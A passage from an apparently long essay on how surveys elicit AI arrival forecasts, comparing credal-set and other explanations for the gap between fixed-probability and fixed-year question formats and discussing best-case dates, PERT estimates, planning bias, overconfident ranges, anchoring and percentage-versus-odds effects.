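| States only what every candidate supports | 5.2, 34, 113 years | 18.4%, 33.5%, 55.8% | None |
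| States what at least one candidate supports | 2.6, 17, 56.5 years | 33.5%, 55.8%, 80.4% | None |
| Weights the candidates equally | 3.5, 23.6, 86.7 years | 26.0%, 44.6%, 68.1% | None |
| Gives the smallest number in either format | 2.6, 17, 56.5 years | 18.4%, 33.5%, 55.8% | Dates earlier in the fixed-probabilities format |
| Gives the largest number in either format | 5.2, 34, 113 years | 33.5%, 55.8%, 80.4% | Dates later in the fixed-probabilities format |

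Lena has the same beliefs in every row of this table. A credal set allows a format gap in either direction, or no gap at all. The comment explains the observed pattern only by assuming a particular way that people choose an answer from the set.

The assumption looks odd when put in terms of bets. Suppose Lena can buy or sell bets at $50 each, and each bet pays $100 if HLMI arrives by a certain year. She would buy only bets with a deadline of 34 years or more, because only then do all her candidate distributions give at least a 50% chance. She would sell only those with a deadline of 17 years or less, and would do neither in between. Under the proposal, a respondent who gives a date answers like a seller naming the last bet she would sell, while a respondent who gives a probability answers like a buyer naming her highest price. The questionnaires don't mention bets or suggest taking different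 sides of one.

Caution can't explain the switch, because a consistently cautious person stays on the lower curve. This is a difficulty for the proposal, because the Ellsberg choices are among the best-known evidence that people have imprecise beliefs. Those choices fit someone who always goes by the lower probability of whatever they are betting on. If survey respondents decided what to claim in the same way, they would follow the minimum-probability reading and the formats would agree. A consistent wish to warn people about early AGI can't explain the switch either, because it would keep the respondent on the upper curve.

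The wording of the questions might cause this. "How many years until you expect" a given probability could lead respondents to look for the earliest time at which that probability is defensible, while "How likely is it" could lead them to look for a probability they would endorse. Lena would then be answering two different questions correctly. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that respondents understand the questions this way.

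A simpler possibility is that people report the smallest number that seems acceptable. This would fit the proposal's two formulas, which are both minimums. Someone who moves forward from the present year until a date seems defensible will stop at the earliest date among the candidate distributions, and someone who moves up from 0% until a probability seems defensible will stop at the lowest probability among them. The rule is the same in both formats, but the answers fall on opposite edges of the set because a low date means early arrival and a low probability means late arrival.

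This would at least explain the switch, but it would also make the credal set much less important, because a person with one vaguely remembered curve could search for an answer in the same way. And people who can't weight their candidates might just as well answer from somewhere in the middle as stop at an edge.

Asking for the probability that HLMI will *not* exist in 40 years would help test some of these ideas. If Lena gave the smallest number that any candidate supports, she would answer 19.6%, which implies an 80.4% chance that it will exist. Asked directly for the chance that it will exist, she would say 55.8%. Someone with one curve who underestimates how soon HLMI will arrive when given a fixed date should give two answers that add up to 100%. But someone with one curve and a habit of giving low numbers would, like Lena, give answers that add up to less than 100%, so a shortfall would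 not establish that people have credal sets.

The existing surveys fit the proposal imperfectly. The upper curve can never be below the lower curve, so under the two formulas the fixed-probabilities format can never give later dates than the other format. In the 2019 survey it did for several tasks, although few people answered those questions. The proposal also suggests that the gap between formats should be largest for events where people are least sure which distribution to use. In 2023 the gap was much smaller for FAOL than for HLMI, even though respondents put FAOL decades later and so might be expected to be less sure which distribution to use for it.

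The formulas also don't explain Grace's observation that people give a different 10% date when the survey also asks for 50% and 90% dates. *Imprecise Probability I* quotes this observation, alongside the format gap, as something that imprecise probability can explain. But Lena's earliest 10% date is 2.6 years away whether or not the survey asks her for the other dates. Her answer would differ only if the extra questions changed either the set of candidates she thinks of or how she chooses among them.

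### When the candidates cross

In Lena's example, one candidate is earlier than the other at every probability. Real disagreements about AI often lack this consistent order. Someone might take seriously both the view that current methods will either lead to HLMI soon or turn out to be a dead end, and the view that progress will be slow but reliable.

Suppose the "soon or never" candidate gives HLMI a 60% chance of arriving within 10 years, spread evenly over that time, and no chance of arriving later. The "gradual" candidate rises evenly from zero to 10% by year 10, then evenly to 90% by year 50. The curves cross at year 35, when both are at 60%.

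| | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | By year 10 | By year 20 | By year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon or never | 1.7 years | 8.3 years | None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gradual | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Reported under the proposal | 1.7 years | 8.3 years | 50 years | 10% | 30% | 60% |

The respondent's 10% and 50% dates come from the "soon or never" candidate, and the 90% date comes from the gradual one. No single candidate or blend of them gives all three dates, because only the unblended "soon or never" candidate reaches 10% as early as 1.7 years, and it never reaches 90%. Together, the dates seem to describe a belief the respondent doesn't hold, that HLMI will probably arrive within nine years and almost certainly within 50.

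The probabilities have the same problem. Only the gradual candidate gives a probability as low as 10% by year 10, but it gives 70% by year 40, and the reported 60% comes from the other candidate. A survey team that fitted a smooth curve to either set of three answers would be estimating a distribution that the respondent doesn't hold.

The minimum-probability reading also removes the disagreement between the formats here, but it doesn't recover a single belief. The lower curve follows the gradual candidate until year 35 and then stays at 60%. A person using it consistently would answer 10 years for the 10% date, 30 years for the 50% date and "never" for the 90% date, even though one of their candidates reaches 90% in year 50.

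These answers make more sense as limits than as points on someone's curve. Every candidate gives at least a 60% chance by year 40, and none reaches 50% before year 8.3. But limits can't be used for every calculation that works on a single curve. On a single curve, the chance of arrival between years 20 and 40 is the difference between the two cumulative probabilities. Subtracting the reported 30% from the reported 60% gives 30%, but the gradual candidate gives that period 40% and the "soon or never" candidate gives it zero.

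Even when they don't cross, the upper and lower curves contain less information than the credal set. One of Lena's two candidates gives HLMI a 25% chance of arriving between years 17 and 34, and the other gives it 21%. A curve that reached 50% in year 17 and stayed there until year 34 would also fit between her upper and lower curves, but it would give HLMI no chance of arriving in that period. Troffaes and Destercke define a p-box as admitting every cumulative curve between its edges, so it includes this one, which Lena would reject.

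A set of possible curves can also come from the survey rather than the respondent. Troffaes and Destercke mention that p-boxes arise when an expert gives only a few quantiles, such as a 10% or a 50% date. If a person with a single curve gives 10, 30 and 100 years for their 10%, 50% and 90% dates, their probability for year 60 could be anything between 50% and 90%. They may know the exact figure, and the survey team could narrow the range by asking. Asking Lena more questions of the same kind would only add points to whichever edge she happened to be using.

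## What best-case and worst-case dates mean

People are more likely to describe their uncertainty about AGI with a phrase like "2028 at best, 2045 at worst" than with a pair of curves. Such a phrase can mean at least three different things. Depending on which one the speaker has in mind, the probability of AGI by 2028 could be 10%, about zero, or anything up to 50%.

### Three readings of one range

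Suppose a forecaster, Omar, gives this range and regards early arrival as the better outcome. Each year stands for the end of that year.

Omar's best-case and worst-case dates, 2028 and 2045, may be two points on a single cumulative curve, such as his 10% and 90% dates. In that case, he gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, an 80% chance of arriving between 2028 and 2045, and a 10% chance of arriving later or never. The words "best" and "worst" don't specify these percentages, so he could equally mean his 5% and 95% dates.

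He may instead mean the earliest and latest dates he thinks possible. He would then be ruling out AGI before 2028 and sure of it by 2045. On this reading, anyone who thinks AGI might never arrive can't give a worst-case date.

Or Omar may have several candidate distributions that he can't weight, and be giving the earliest and latest of their dates. If these are their 50% dates, AGI has a 50% chance by 2028 under his fastest candidate and a lower chance under the others, so the probability by 2028 is anything up to 50%. Under his slowest candidate, AGI has a 50% chance by 2045, so there is also a 50% chance that it arrives after his "worst-case" date or never.

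| What "2028 at best, 2045 at worst" means | Probability by 2028 | Probability by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% dates on one curve | 10% | 90% |
| Limits of what is possible | About 0% | About 100% |
| Earliest and latest of the candidates' 50% dates | At most 50% | At least 50% |

The readings also differ in how likely AGI is to arrive inside the range. The probability is 80% on the first reading and nearly 100% on the second, but it can be below 50% on the third. For example, suppose Omar has two candidates of the same form as Lena's, each with a constant yearly chance of arrival from the end of 2026. On the fast candidate, the chance that AGI has arrived is 50% by 2028 and 99.9% by 2045, so the chance that it arrives between those dates is just under 50%. On the slow candidate, the chance is 7% by 2028 and 50% by 2045, which leaves 43% between them.

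The third reading also depends on which of the candidates' dates Omar is comparing. If 2028 is the earliest of their 10% dates and 2045 is the latest of their 90% dates, then AGI has at most a 10% chance by 2028 and at least a 90% chance by 2045. These are the same numbers as on the first reading, but here they are limits, and the two dates may come from different candidates.

### How a 10% date became an optimistic one

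Forecasters don't always choose these labels themselves. In their survey of 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. In 2015, the blog Wait But Why described the survey in a widely read post about superintelligence. The post quotes the question correctly but then paraphrases it as asking for an "optimistic year", a "realistic guess" and a "safe guess". In the list of results just below, the safe guess becomes the "pessimistic year". The advertising agency Ogilvy later reprinted the account, including the labels.

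The survey question contains none of these words. "Safe guess" is a fair description of a 90% date, since it suggests a date the respondent is fairly confident about. "Pessimistic year" suggests the date by which HLMI arrives even if things go badly, which is closer to an upper limit. The post also tells its teenage readers that the median respondent is "almost certain" AGI will arrive in their lifetime. But a respondent with a 90% date of 2075 still sees a 10% chance that it won't have arrived by then.

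The relabelling matters when people check old forecasts. Someone who gave 2022 as their 10% date for HLMI thought there was a 90% chance that it would not exist by then. If 2022 is relabelled as the optimists' prediction, the forecast looks like a failure because the year passed without HLMI.

The year 2022 was the median 10% date of everyone who gave one, but "optimistic year" also makes it sound like the answer of the optimistic respondents. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups, whose differences show how poorly the labels fit. The last column gives the average probability each group assigned to HLMI having an "extremely bad" long-run effect, which the questionnaire describes as an existential catastrophe.

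| Group | Responses | Median 10% date | Median 50% date | Median 90% date | Extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |

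The Greek group's median answers covered the widest range, with the earliest 10% date and the latest 90% date of any group. This description is simpler than Wait But Why's labels, which would make the group both the most optimistic and the most pessimistic.

In their timing questions, the large researcher surveys of 2016 to 2023 give respondents a probability and ask for a date, or give a date and ask for a probability. They don't ask for best or worst cases. If an article quotes a "best-case" year from one of these surveys, someone added the label afterwards, and the year could be a 10% date or the answer of an unusually optimistic part of the sample.

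An older poll came close to asking for a best case. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results of votes taken at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. One question asked for "the earliest" that machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 voters, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". Taken literally, these answers mean that about four in five thought it impossible before 2056. Yet in Müller and Bostrom's own survey, only 2 of 170 respondents said that the probability of HLMI would never reach 10%. The comparison is rough because the two surveys asked different people about different targets, but many of the 2006 voters probably ignored the word "earliest" and said when they expected it to happen.

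### When early arrival is the worst case

Wait But Why calls early arrival optimistic. The commenter who suggested the credal-set explanation of the format gap instead uses "worst case" for the earliest date that any candidate distribution supports. This usage appears in a comment under *Things I believe about making surveys, after making some surveys*, another posting of Katja Grace's survey advice.

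Either an early or a late date can reasonably be called the best case. Someone who hopes AGI will cure diseases may want it soon, while someone who thinks it could kill everyone may want as much time as possible to prepare. Wait But Why's post argues that superintelligence could lead to human extinction or to something like immortality, so its "optimistic year" could turn out to be a very bad one.

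Someone who expects AGI early may also expect it to go badly. Of the groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey, participants in the AGI conferences gave the earliest 50% date and the highest probability of existential catastrophe. They also gave a 28% probability to an extremely good outcome, slightly above the 24% average for all respondents. The questionnaire measured views of the outcome separately from dates, so calling this group's early dates optimistic would be a guess.

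Averaging best-case and worst-case dates can mislead when respondents disagree about whether early arrival is good. For example, ten respondents might all think AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2045. Five regard early arrival as good, so they give 2028 as the best case and 2045 as the worst. The other five regard it as bad and give the same dates the other way round. The average best-case and worst-case dates are then both 2036.5, even though every respondent gave a 17-year range.

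Someone who replied to the credal-set comment also has many candidate distributions and no usable weights for them, but doubts that people answer with the extremes. For this person, the true worst case is that a superintelligent AI already exists and they are living in its simulation, and the true best case is that humans can never create AGI. Neither would be much use as a survey answer. They expect to give "something in the interior" instead, depending on the wording of the question and perhaps on what they had for breakfast. So the earliest and latest dates from a person's candidate distributions mean little unless we know which distributions they took seriously enough to include.

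Writers can avoid confusion over whether "best case" means sooner or later by calling the sooner date the *early date* and the other the *late date*. They can then say what each date stands for and report separately whether the person thinks early arrival would be good. When the answers are probabilities of arrival by a given year, the higher one corresponds to early arrival and the lower one to late arrival.

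| Original label | Reworded |
|---|---|
| Wait But Why's "optimistic year", 2022 | Median 10% date |
| Wait But Why's "realistic year", 2040 | Median 50% date |
| Wait But Why's "pessimistic year", 2075 | Median 90% date, among those who gave one |
| The commenter's "worst case" for a date | Earliest date at which any candidate reaches the stated probability |
| The commenter's "best case" for a probability | Lowest probability that any candidate gives by the stated year |

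If a writer gives only one date, such as "AGI by 2045 in the worst case", and doesn't say whether they want AGI to come early, quoting the label is safer than guessing whether it means the early or late end of the range.

### What project planners ask for

Engineers have asked people for early and late dates for decades, and they ran into the same ambiguity. In 1958 the US Navy introduced the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT) to manage the development of the Polaris missile. As Rodgers (1965), in *Judgment Estimates of the Moments of Hypothetical Performance Time Distributions*, explains, someone who knows a task well estimates its shortest possible duration *a*, its most likely duration *m* and its longest possible duration *b*. The planner then calculates:

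- Mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6
- Variance = (b − a)² / 36

The second formula assumes that the range from *a* to *b* is six standard deviations wide, so it needs answers of the second kind, the limits of what is possible. Moder and Phillips, whose work Rodgers reviews, thought it unrealistic to ask for such limits, since nobody can have experienced them, and proposed asking for the 10% and 90% points instead. Rodgers recommended the 5% and 95% points. An "optimistic" time in a project plan can therefore be a 0%, 5% or 10% point, depending on whose advice the planner follows.

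The choice of interpretation greatly affects the standard deviation. Omar's range, 2028 to 2045, is 17 years wide. If those dates are the limits of what is possible, the PERT formula gives a standard deviation of 17/6, or 2.8 years. If they are his 5% and 95% dates, Rodgers's formula divides the squared range by 10.2 instead of 36, and the standard deviation is 5.3 years. If they are his 10% and 90% dates and his distribution is normal, the standard deviation is 6.6 years. The mean changes much less. With a most likely date of 2032, both the original formula and Rodgers's version give a mean in the middle of 2034.

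Rodgers tested how well people could estimate these numbers. The participants were students and employees of a tyre company, some of them trained in PERT. Each received lists of past completion times for three parts of a job, two of which ran at the same time before the third began. They used the lists to estimate the mean duration of the whole job, its most likely duration, and its end points, 5% points and 10% points. Rodgers had generated the lists from known distributions, so he could calculate the right answers.

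All three kinds of range gave equally good estimates of the mean, but the 5% points gave significantly better estimates of the variance than either the end points or the 10% points. A later paper, *Judgment Estimates of the Moments of Pert Type Distributions*, also found 5% and 95% points better than the end points, mainly because the calculation then depends less on the shape of the distribution. It cites only "some experimental evidence" that people can estimate the 5% and 95% points more accurately.

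These results favour naming a percentage over asking for the shortest and longest possible time, but they don't show which percentage suits AGI forecasts. Rodgers's participants had lists of similar jobs in front of them, all finished, and no such record exists for AGI.

### What people do with a worst case

Asking for a worst case might make people think about what could go wrong. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues tested this in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (2000). They asked students to choose one of their own assignments due within three weeks and describe how they would complete it. Some wrote a best-case scenario, in which everything went as well as possible, while others wrote a worst-case or realistic one. Each student then gave the completion date the scenario implied and, after that, predicted when they would really finish.

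| Scenario | Date implied by the scenario | Final prediction | Actual completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 2.4 days before the deadline | 1.5 days before | 0.5 days after |
| Realistic | 1.4 days before | 1.1 days before | 0.3 days before |
| Worst case | 0.7 days after | 1.4 days before | 0.1 days before |

The realistic scenarios looked much like the best-case ones. They included about half a problem on average, compared with almost six in the worst-case scenarios, and the dates they implied did not differ significantly from the best-case dates. The final predictions were about the same in all three groups. Even students who had just described a worst case expected to finish more than a day early. Two thirds of all participants finished later than they had predicted.

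"Realistic" estimates are similar to "best case" ones, so Wait But Why's middle label, "realistic," calls for caution. A survey that asked for a realistic year might get earlier answers than one that asked for a 50% date, even if its designers meant the same thing by both.

In another experiment, students wrote both a best case and a worst case, in which everything went as badly as possible, for the same assignment. On average, the best-case dates were about three days before the deadline, the worst-case dates were 0.4 days before it, and the students finished 0.7 days before it. Because the worst-case dates were fairly close to the average finish, they were poor limits on how late students would finish, but better predictions than the best-case dates.

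The students may have ignored their worst cases because these seemed far-fetched. To test this, Newby-Clark and colleagues asked another group to write either an optimistic or a pessimistic scenario about completing their tax returns, and to make it either plausible or implausible. Plausibility increased the effect of optimistic scenarios on people's predictions, but did not increase the effect of pessimistic ones.

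Other students then read these scenarios and predicted when the writers would finish. These readers did take the pessimistic scenarios seriously, predicting completion about 22 days before the tax deadline after an optimistic scenario and 6 days before it after a pessimistic one. But they took both kinds too seriously. Among the writers whose completion dates the team could check, those with pessimistic scenarios finished about 13 days before the deadline, compared with the 6 their readers had predicted. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), an earlier paper by some of the same psychologists, likewise found that people underestimate their own completion times but not other people's.

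Newby-Clark and colleagues think that people disregard pessimistic scenarios about their own tasks because they want things to go well and believe they can overcome obstacles. If so, the finding may not apply to AGI forecasts. Most forecasters are predicting the work of thousands of other people, with no deadline, which makes them more like the participants who read other people's scenarios than those who wrote their own. The experiments also didn't cover group projects. But AI researchers are predicting progress in their own field, and many of them want it to succeed.

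The direction of any such bias would also depend on what the forecaster hopes for. In the experiments, the unwelcome scenario was always the late one, so ignoring it made predictions too early. A forecaster who dreads AGI might ignore the scenarios in which it comes soon and give dates that are too late.

Wishful thinking is probably not the only cause. *Backward planning*, a later paper on predictions of completion times, notes that people's mental scenarios tend to be simplified and leave out peripheral details. A scenario for AGI could omit many small delays even if the person imagining it had no preference about the date. It could also omit sources of faster progress, so this explanation also doesn't settle whether the predicted date is too early or too late.

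### Ranges that are too narrow

Even when people understand what a range should mean, they tend to make it too narrow. *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, part of a US Government Accountability Office guide, covers three-point cost estimates, which give a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. It notes that the range from experts' minimum to their maximum has turned out to represent only 60% to 85% of possible outcomes, so analysts sometimes widen it.

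If this also holds for dates, a person who tries to give limits may actually give something closer to percentiles. Suppose Omar means that AGI before 2028 or after 2045 is impossible, but ranges like his contain the true date only 60% to 85% of the time. If the misses fall equally on both sides, AGI has a 7.5% to 20% chance of arriving by 2028. A reader recording what Omar thinks should still put that chance at about zero, but should use a higher number when deciding how much to rely on his range.

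GAO also points out that it can be hard to tell what a worst-case figure is based on. A manager who says that an aircraft's frame could cost $22 million at worst may be assuming expensive materials, slow work or both, and may have added something for general uncertainty. A worst-case date for AGI has the same problem, since someone could answer 2045 because they expect a particular obstacle or because they have a vague feeling that things take longer than expected.

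Some evidence about ranges is specific to AI. In November 2024, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini invited readers of his website to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030 (Carlini 2024, *You should forecast the future of AI*). For numerical questions, he asked for a range that the reader was 90% confident would contain the answer. Carlini (2025) published the readers' forecasts the following February, before most of them could be scored.

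One question was what percentage of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Readers' 90% ranges were so narrow and scattered that any result would fall outside at least half of them. If the ranges were well calibrated, about 90% would contain the result over many such questions. Carlini could therefore tell that the group was overconfident before the result was known, although he couldn't tell which readers would be wrong.

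Some of the programming forecasts were probably wrong on the day people made them. Their upper limits were below 50%, though Carlini thinks the best model at the time could already beat half the participants in some contests. Readers could have guaranteed that their range contained the answer by giving 0% to 100%. Hardly anyone needs a range that wide, but the ranges on other questions were narrow too. At least a few people were 90% confident that the value of the leading AI companies would be between $300 billion and $500 billion. One cautious reader answered $2 billion to $20 trillion.

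Carlini found this overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought AI was a fad. His readers chose to take part, so they may not resemble AI researchers. He also asked for quantities in given years rather than for the date of AGI, and question format can affect how wide a range people give. Still, his results are a good reason not to treat a narrow range of AGI dates as a sign that the forecaster knows more. We can't tell from them how much to widen the range, because that would require a record of how often AGI forecasters' ranges had contained the true date.

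## Other explanations of the gap

A respondent with a single cumulative curve could also answer the two formats differently if something distorts the answers they read off it. To compare the ways this might happen, suppose another respondent, Ben, has one curve of the same form as Lena's candidate curves, and it reaches 50% after 24 years. The table compares the answers he would give if he read his curve accurately with the median 2023 answers on HLMI.

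| | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, reading accurately | 3.6 years | 24 years | 80 years | 25% | 44% | 69% |
| Median answers, 2023 | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years | 10% | 30% | 50% |

Ben's curve lies between the survey's two pooled curves, so we can't tell from it which format distorts beliefs more. We can still use his case to test the rival explanations. An explanation of the HLMI gap has to show why Ben's dates would imply faster progress than his probabilities do, at 10% as well as at 50%.

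### Producing dates and judging probabilities

A fixed-probabilities question gives people a probability and asks for a year, while a fixed-years question gives them a year and asks for the probability. Grace and colleagues note that timeline surveys before 2016 used fixed probabilities, whereas psychologists studying forecasting used fixed values of the quantity being forecast. They cite earlier work by Joe Tidwell, Thomas Wallsten and others that found differences between the two methods.

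In *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) suggest that people recall a few similar cases and treat them as the whole range of possibilities. Someone estimating the population of Burma, for example, might think of four other Asian countries whose populations they know. This explanation requires neither a credal set nor any bias in how people think.

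Such a small sample works quite well for judging a probability. If one of the four countries has a population in a given range, the person says 25%, and these answers are about right on average. The sample works badly for producing a range, because a few cases usually leave out the extremes and may all be too high or too low. With four cases from a normal distribution, a range meant to contain the true value half the time does so only 34% of the time.

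Hansson and colleagues tested this on 40 students. Half gave ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries, aiming to be 50%, 75% or 100% certain that each range contained the true figure. The other half saw those ranges and judged how likely each one was to contain it. Both groups were overconfident, but the students who gave the ranges were significantly more so (p = 0.004). The judges' stated probabilities were about 10 percentage points too high on average. When the judges then gave their own ranges for the same countries, they became about as overconfident as the first group.

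This last result matters because the format changed how well the same person did on the same countries, whereas the AI surveys only compare different people. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reports two more experiments in which overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged ranges instead of producing them.

For example, suppose Ben imagines three ways AI could develop, each with an arrival date drawn at random from his curve. When asked for dates, he gives the earliest as his 10% date, the middle one as his 50% date and the latest as his 90% date. The earliest of three draws is as likely to fall before year 8 as after it, so the 10% date he gives is typically 8 years away, while the 10% date on his curve is 3.6 years away. The 50% date he gives is typically 24 years away, which matches his curve, and the 90% date is typically 55 years away instead of 80. When asked for the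 probability that AI arrives within a given period, he answers with the share of the three dates that fall within it, and on average this matches his curve.

Small samples would therefore make the fixed-probabilities curve too steep, but the two formats would still agree at 50%. This fits the narrower tasks in 2016, where the usual gap was much clearer at 90% than at 50%. It doesn't fit HLMI. If small samples explained the gap, people asked for dates would give a later 10% date than the other group's answers imply. In 2023 they gave an earlier one, 5 years away compared with 10.

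It is also unclear what the remembered cases would be, since no AGI exists. Hansson and colleagues are convinced that the model extends to any continuous quantity, including interest rates and share prices, but their participants recalled facts about countries. A person thinking about AGI might draw on past technologies or on a few scenarios they have read, and nobody knows whether these cases behave like random draws.

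The format of a question can change people's answers even when they have no doubt about which distribution is right. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild controlled the information each participant saw, so that every question had an unambiguous correct answer. People's intuitions could be highly accurate, but their accuracy depended strongly on how the question was asked. These participants had no reason to hold several candidate distributions, so a gap between formats can't by itself be evidence that people have credal sets.

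The research does not clearly favour either format. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* describes an experiment that used a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector whose size represents a probability. Participants either found the value of a quantity that matched a fixed sector or judged the probability of fixed values. Fixing the values was slightly but consistently better, with more accurate answers and fewer contradictions, and most participants preferred it.

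Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, favour asking for values at fixed percentages. They recruited 1,147 people online to forecast quantities such as the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble. In one format, participants gave values for five fixed percentages, and in the other they divided 100% among five ranges. People's accuracy was much more consistent with fixed percentages. Their accuracy in three surveys explained 66% of the variation in their accuracy in two others, compared with 17% when they used ranges.

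These results are less contradictory than they look, because a format can be good at ranking people and still shift everyone's dates in the same direction. Zhu and colleagues wanted to identify good forecasters, and their simulations suggest that the scoring method accounts for part of the difference, because a poor forecaster who gives an extreme probability can get a perfect score by luck. We can't tell from either finding whether HLMI is more likely to arrive near 2040 or 2057.

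### The numbers already in the question

The two formats also show people different numbers, and people tend to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen (*anchoring*). A related habit is to spread answers across the boxes provided, with a low first answer, a high last one and a middle one in between.

We can look for this in the questions about folding laundry, because the fixed-years version had 10 years as its earliest date in 2016 and as its latest in 2019.

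| Chance of laundry folding within 10 years | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by the median dates | 90% | 50% |
| Median stated probability | 55% | 80% |

Answers in the two formats moved in opposite directions. A real change in expectations or the stricter definition used in 2019 should have moved both the same way. If respondents tend to give a higher probability to the last date on a list, that would explain why only the stated probability went up. But the evidence is thin, because only 30 people answered the laundry question in 2016 across both formats.

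Respondents' spreading their answers across the scale can't fully explain even the stated probabilities. The 2023 medians for FAOL were 0%, 2% and 10%, which leave most of the scale unused. The HLMI medians of 10%, 30% and 50% are more evenly spaced, but respondents who believed the probability rises smoothly over time would also give evenly spaced answers.

Spreading would also affect dates. People who must give separate dates for 10%, 50% and 90% have to leave room between them, which could be why Grace finds that people give a different 10% date when it is the only one requested. The list of percentages may also suggest that HLMI is likely to arrive eventually, since asking when its chance will reach 90% implies that it will get that high. Asking about the next 10, 20 and 40 years doesn't imply this, so people who doubt that HLMI will ever arrive may find it easier to give low numbers.

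Another possible anchor is zero. If people search upwards from the present year or from 0% and stop too soon, both dates and probabilities come out too low. Suppose all of Ben's answers are 30% too low:

| | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, 30% too low | 2.6 years | 17 years | 56 years | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| Lena, under the credal-set proposal | 2.6 years | 17 years | 56.5 years | 18% | 34% | 56% |

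Ben's numbers are almost the same as Lena's, and his probabilities for 20 and 40 years are closer to the 2023 medians than hers are. The 30% error was chosen to produce a good match, so the match is not evidence that people behave like Ben.

### Round numbers and fifty-fifty

Most respondents answer in round numbers, which can exaggerate a small difference. If people choose among 10, 20, 50 and 100 years, someone whose true 50% date is 33 years away has to say 20 or 50. A slight shift towards earlier dates could then move a group's median from 50 to 20, making the effect of the question format look much larger than it was. But rounding doesn't by itself favour earlier or later dates, so it can only enlarge a difference that has another cause.

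People say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea, so they may answer 50% in a survey for the same reason. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found too many answers of 50% in surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. The excess appeared when people could answer with any number, but not when they had a scale with explicit options. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, treat these answers as a problem for anyone who relies on the probabilities and look for ways to redistribute them.

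Researchers can also ask people directly what they meant. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. Similarly, an answer of 50% for HLMI within 40 years, the median in 2023, could come from a respondent who weighed the evidence and judged arrival as likely as not, or from one who did not know the chances and would have said 50% for any date.

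The second kind of respondent would flatten the fixed-years curve by raising the early probabilities and lowering the late ones. If four fifths of a group have Ben's beliefs and report them accurately, and one fifth answer 50% to every question, the group's average probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years would be 30%, 45% and 65%, compared with Ben's 25%, 44% and 69%. This effect could therefore widen the gap at 90%, but it would narrow the gap at 10%, for the same reason that small samples do.

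The fifty-fifty habit might also make respondents look surer than they are. If Lena said 50% because she can't choose between her candidates, her answer would look the same as that of someone who thinks the evidence is perfectly balanced. On her lower curve, the 20-year answer should be 33.5%, so the credal-set proposal and the fifty-fifty habit predict different numbers from a similar state of mind.

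### Percentages and odds

The largest change in answers from any of these effects appeared in a survey about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* presents the results of a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of various catastrophes by 2100. The institute ran a public survey alongside it. The respondents were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to Williams, who co-wrote one of the institute's posts on the results.

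In the public survey, the median answer for the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when they were asked for a "1 in X" chance. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, calculates that the second figure is 750,000 times smaller. The median expert in the tournament put extinction at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%. The percentage answers would therefore place the public close to the experts, while the "1 in X" answers would make the public seem far less worried than either group.

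The odds version also gave examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, so it is impossible to say how much of the drop came from the "1 in X" scale and how much from the examples. One reader of the announcement thought that a list of very unlikely events would matter more than the scale. Another expected the effect to persist with few examples, because people mostly see percentages in contexts like elections, where the chances are between 5% and 95%, and see odds in contexts like lotteries.

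The second reader added that 0.1% sounds low while 1 in 1,000 sounds high, although they are equal. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) supports this, reporting that people generally see a risk as smaller when it is given as a percentage than as a frequency such as 1 in 20. Someone who wants to say "possible but extremely unlikely" could therefore answer 1% when asked for a percentage but give a far smaller probability when asked for a frequency. Some people also misread frequencies, taking 1 in 700 to be more likely than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number.

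It is doubtful how far any of this applies to AI researchers. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect surprised the team. They expected it to be smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that even a much smaller effect could still be a factor of a thousand. The reader's arithmetic is correct, but without a test on experts nobody can say who is closer to the truth.

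The response scale can't explain much of the gap for HLMI. Both formats use percentages, and a chance near 50% is too high to produce much of the variation that arises when people put a number on "extremely unlikely". The scale is more likely to affect answers about FAOL. The median probability of FAOL within 20 years was 2%, and a respondent who gave that answer might have written 1 in 50 on an odds scale, or 1 in 50,000.

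### Questions that people misread

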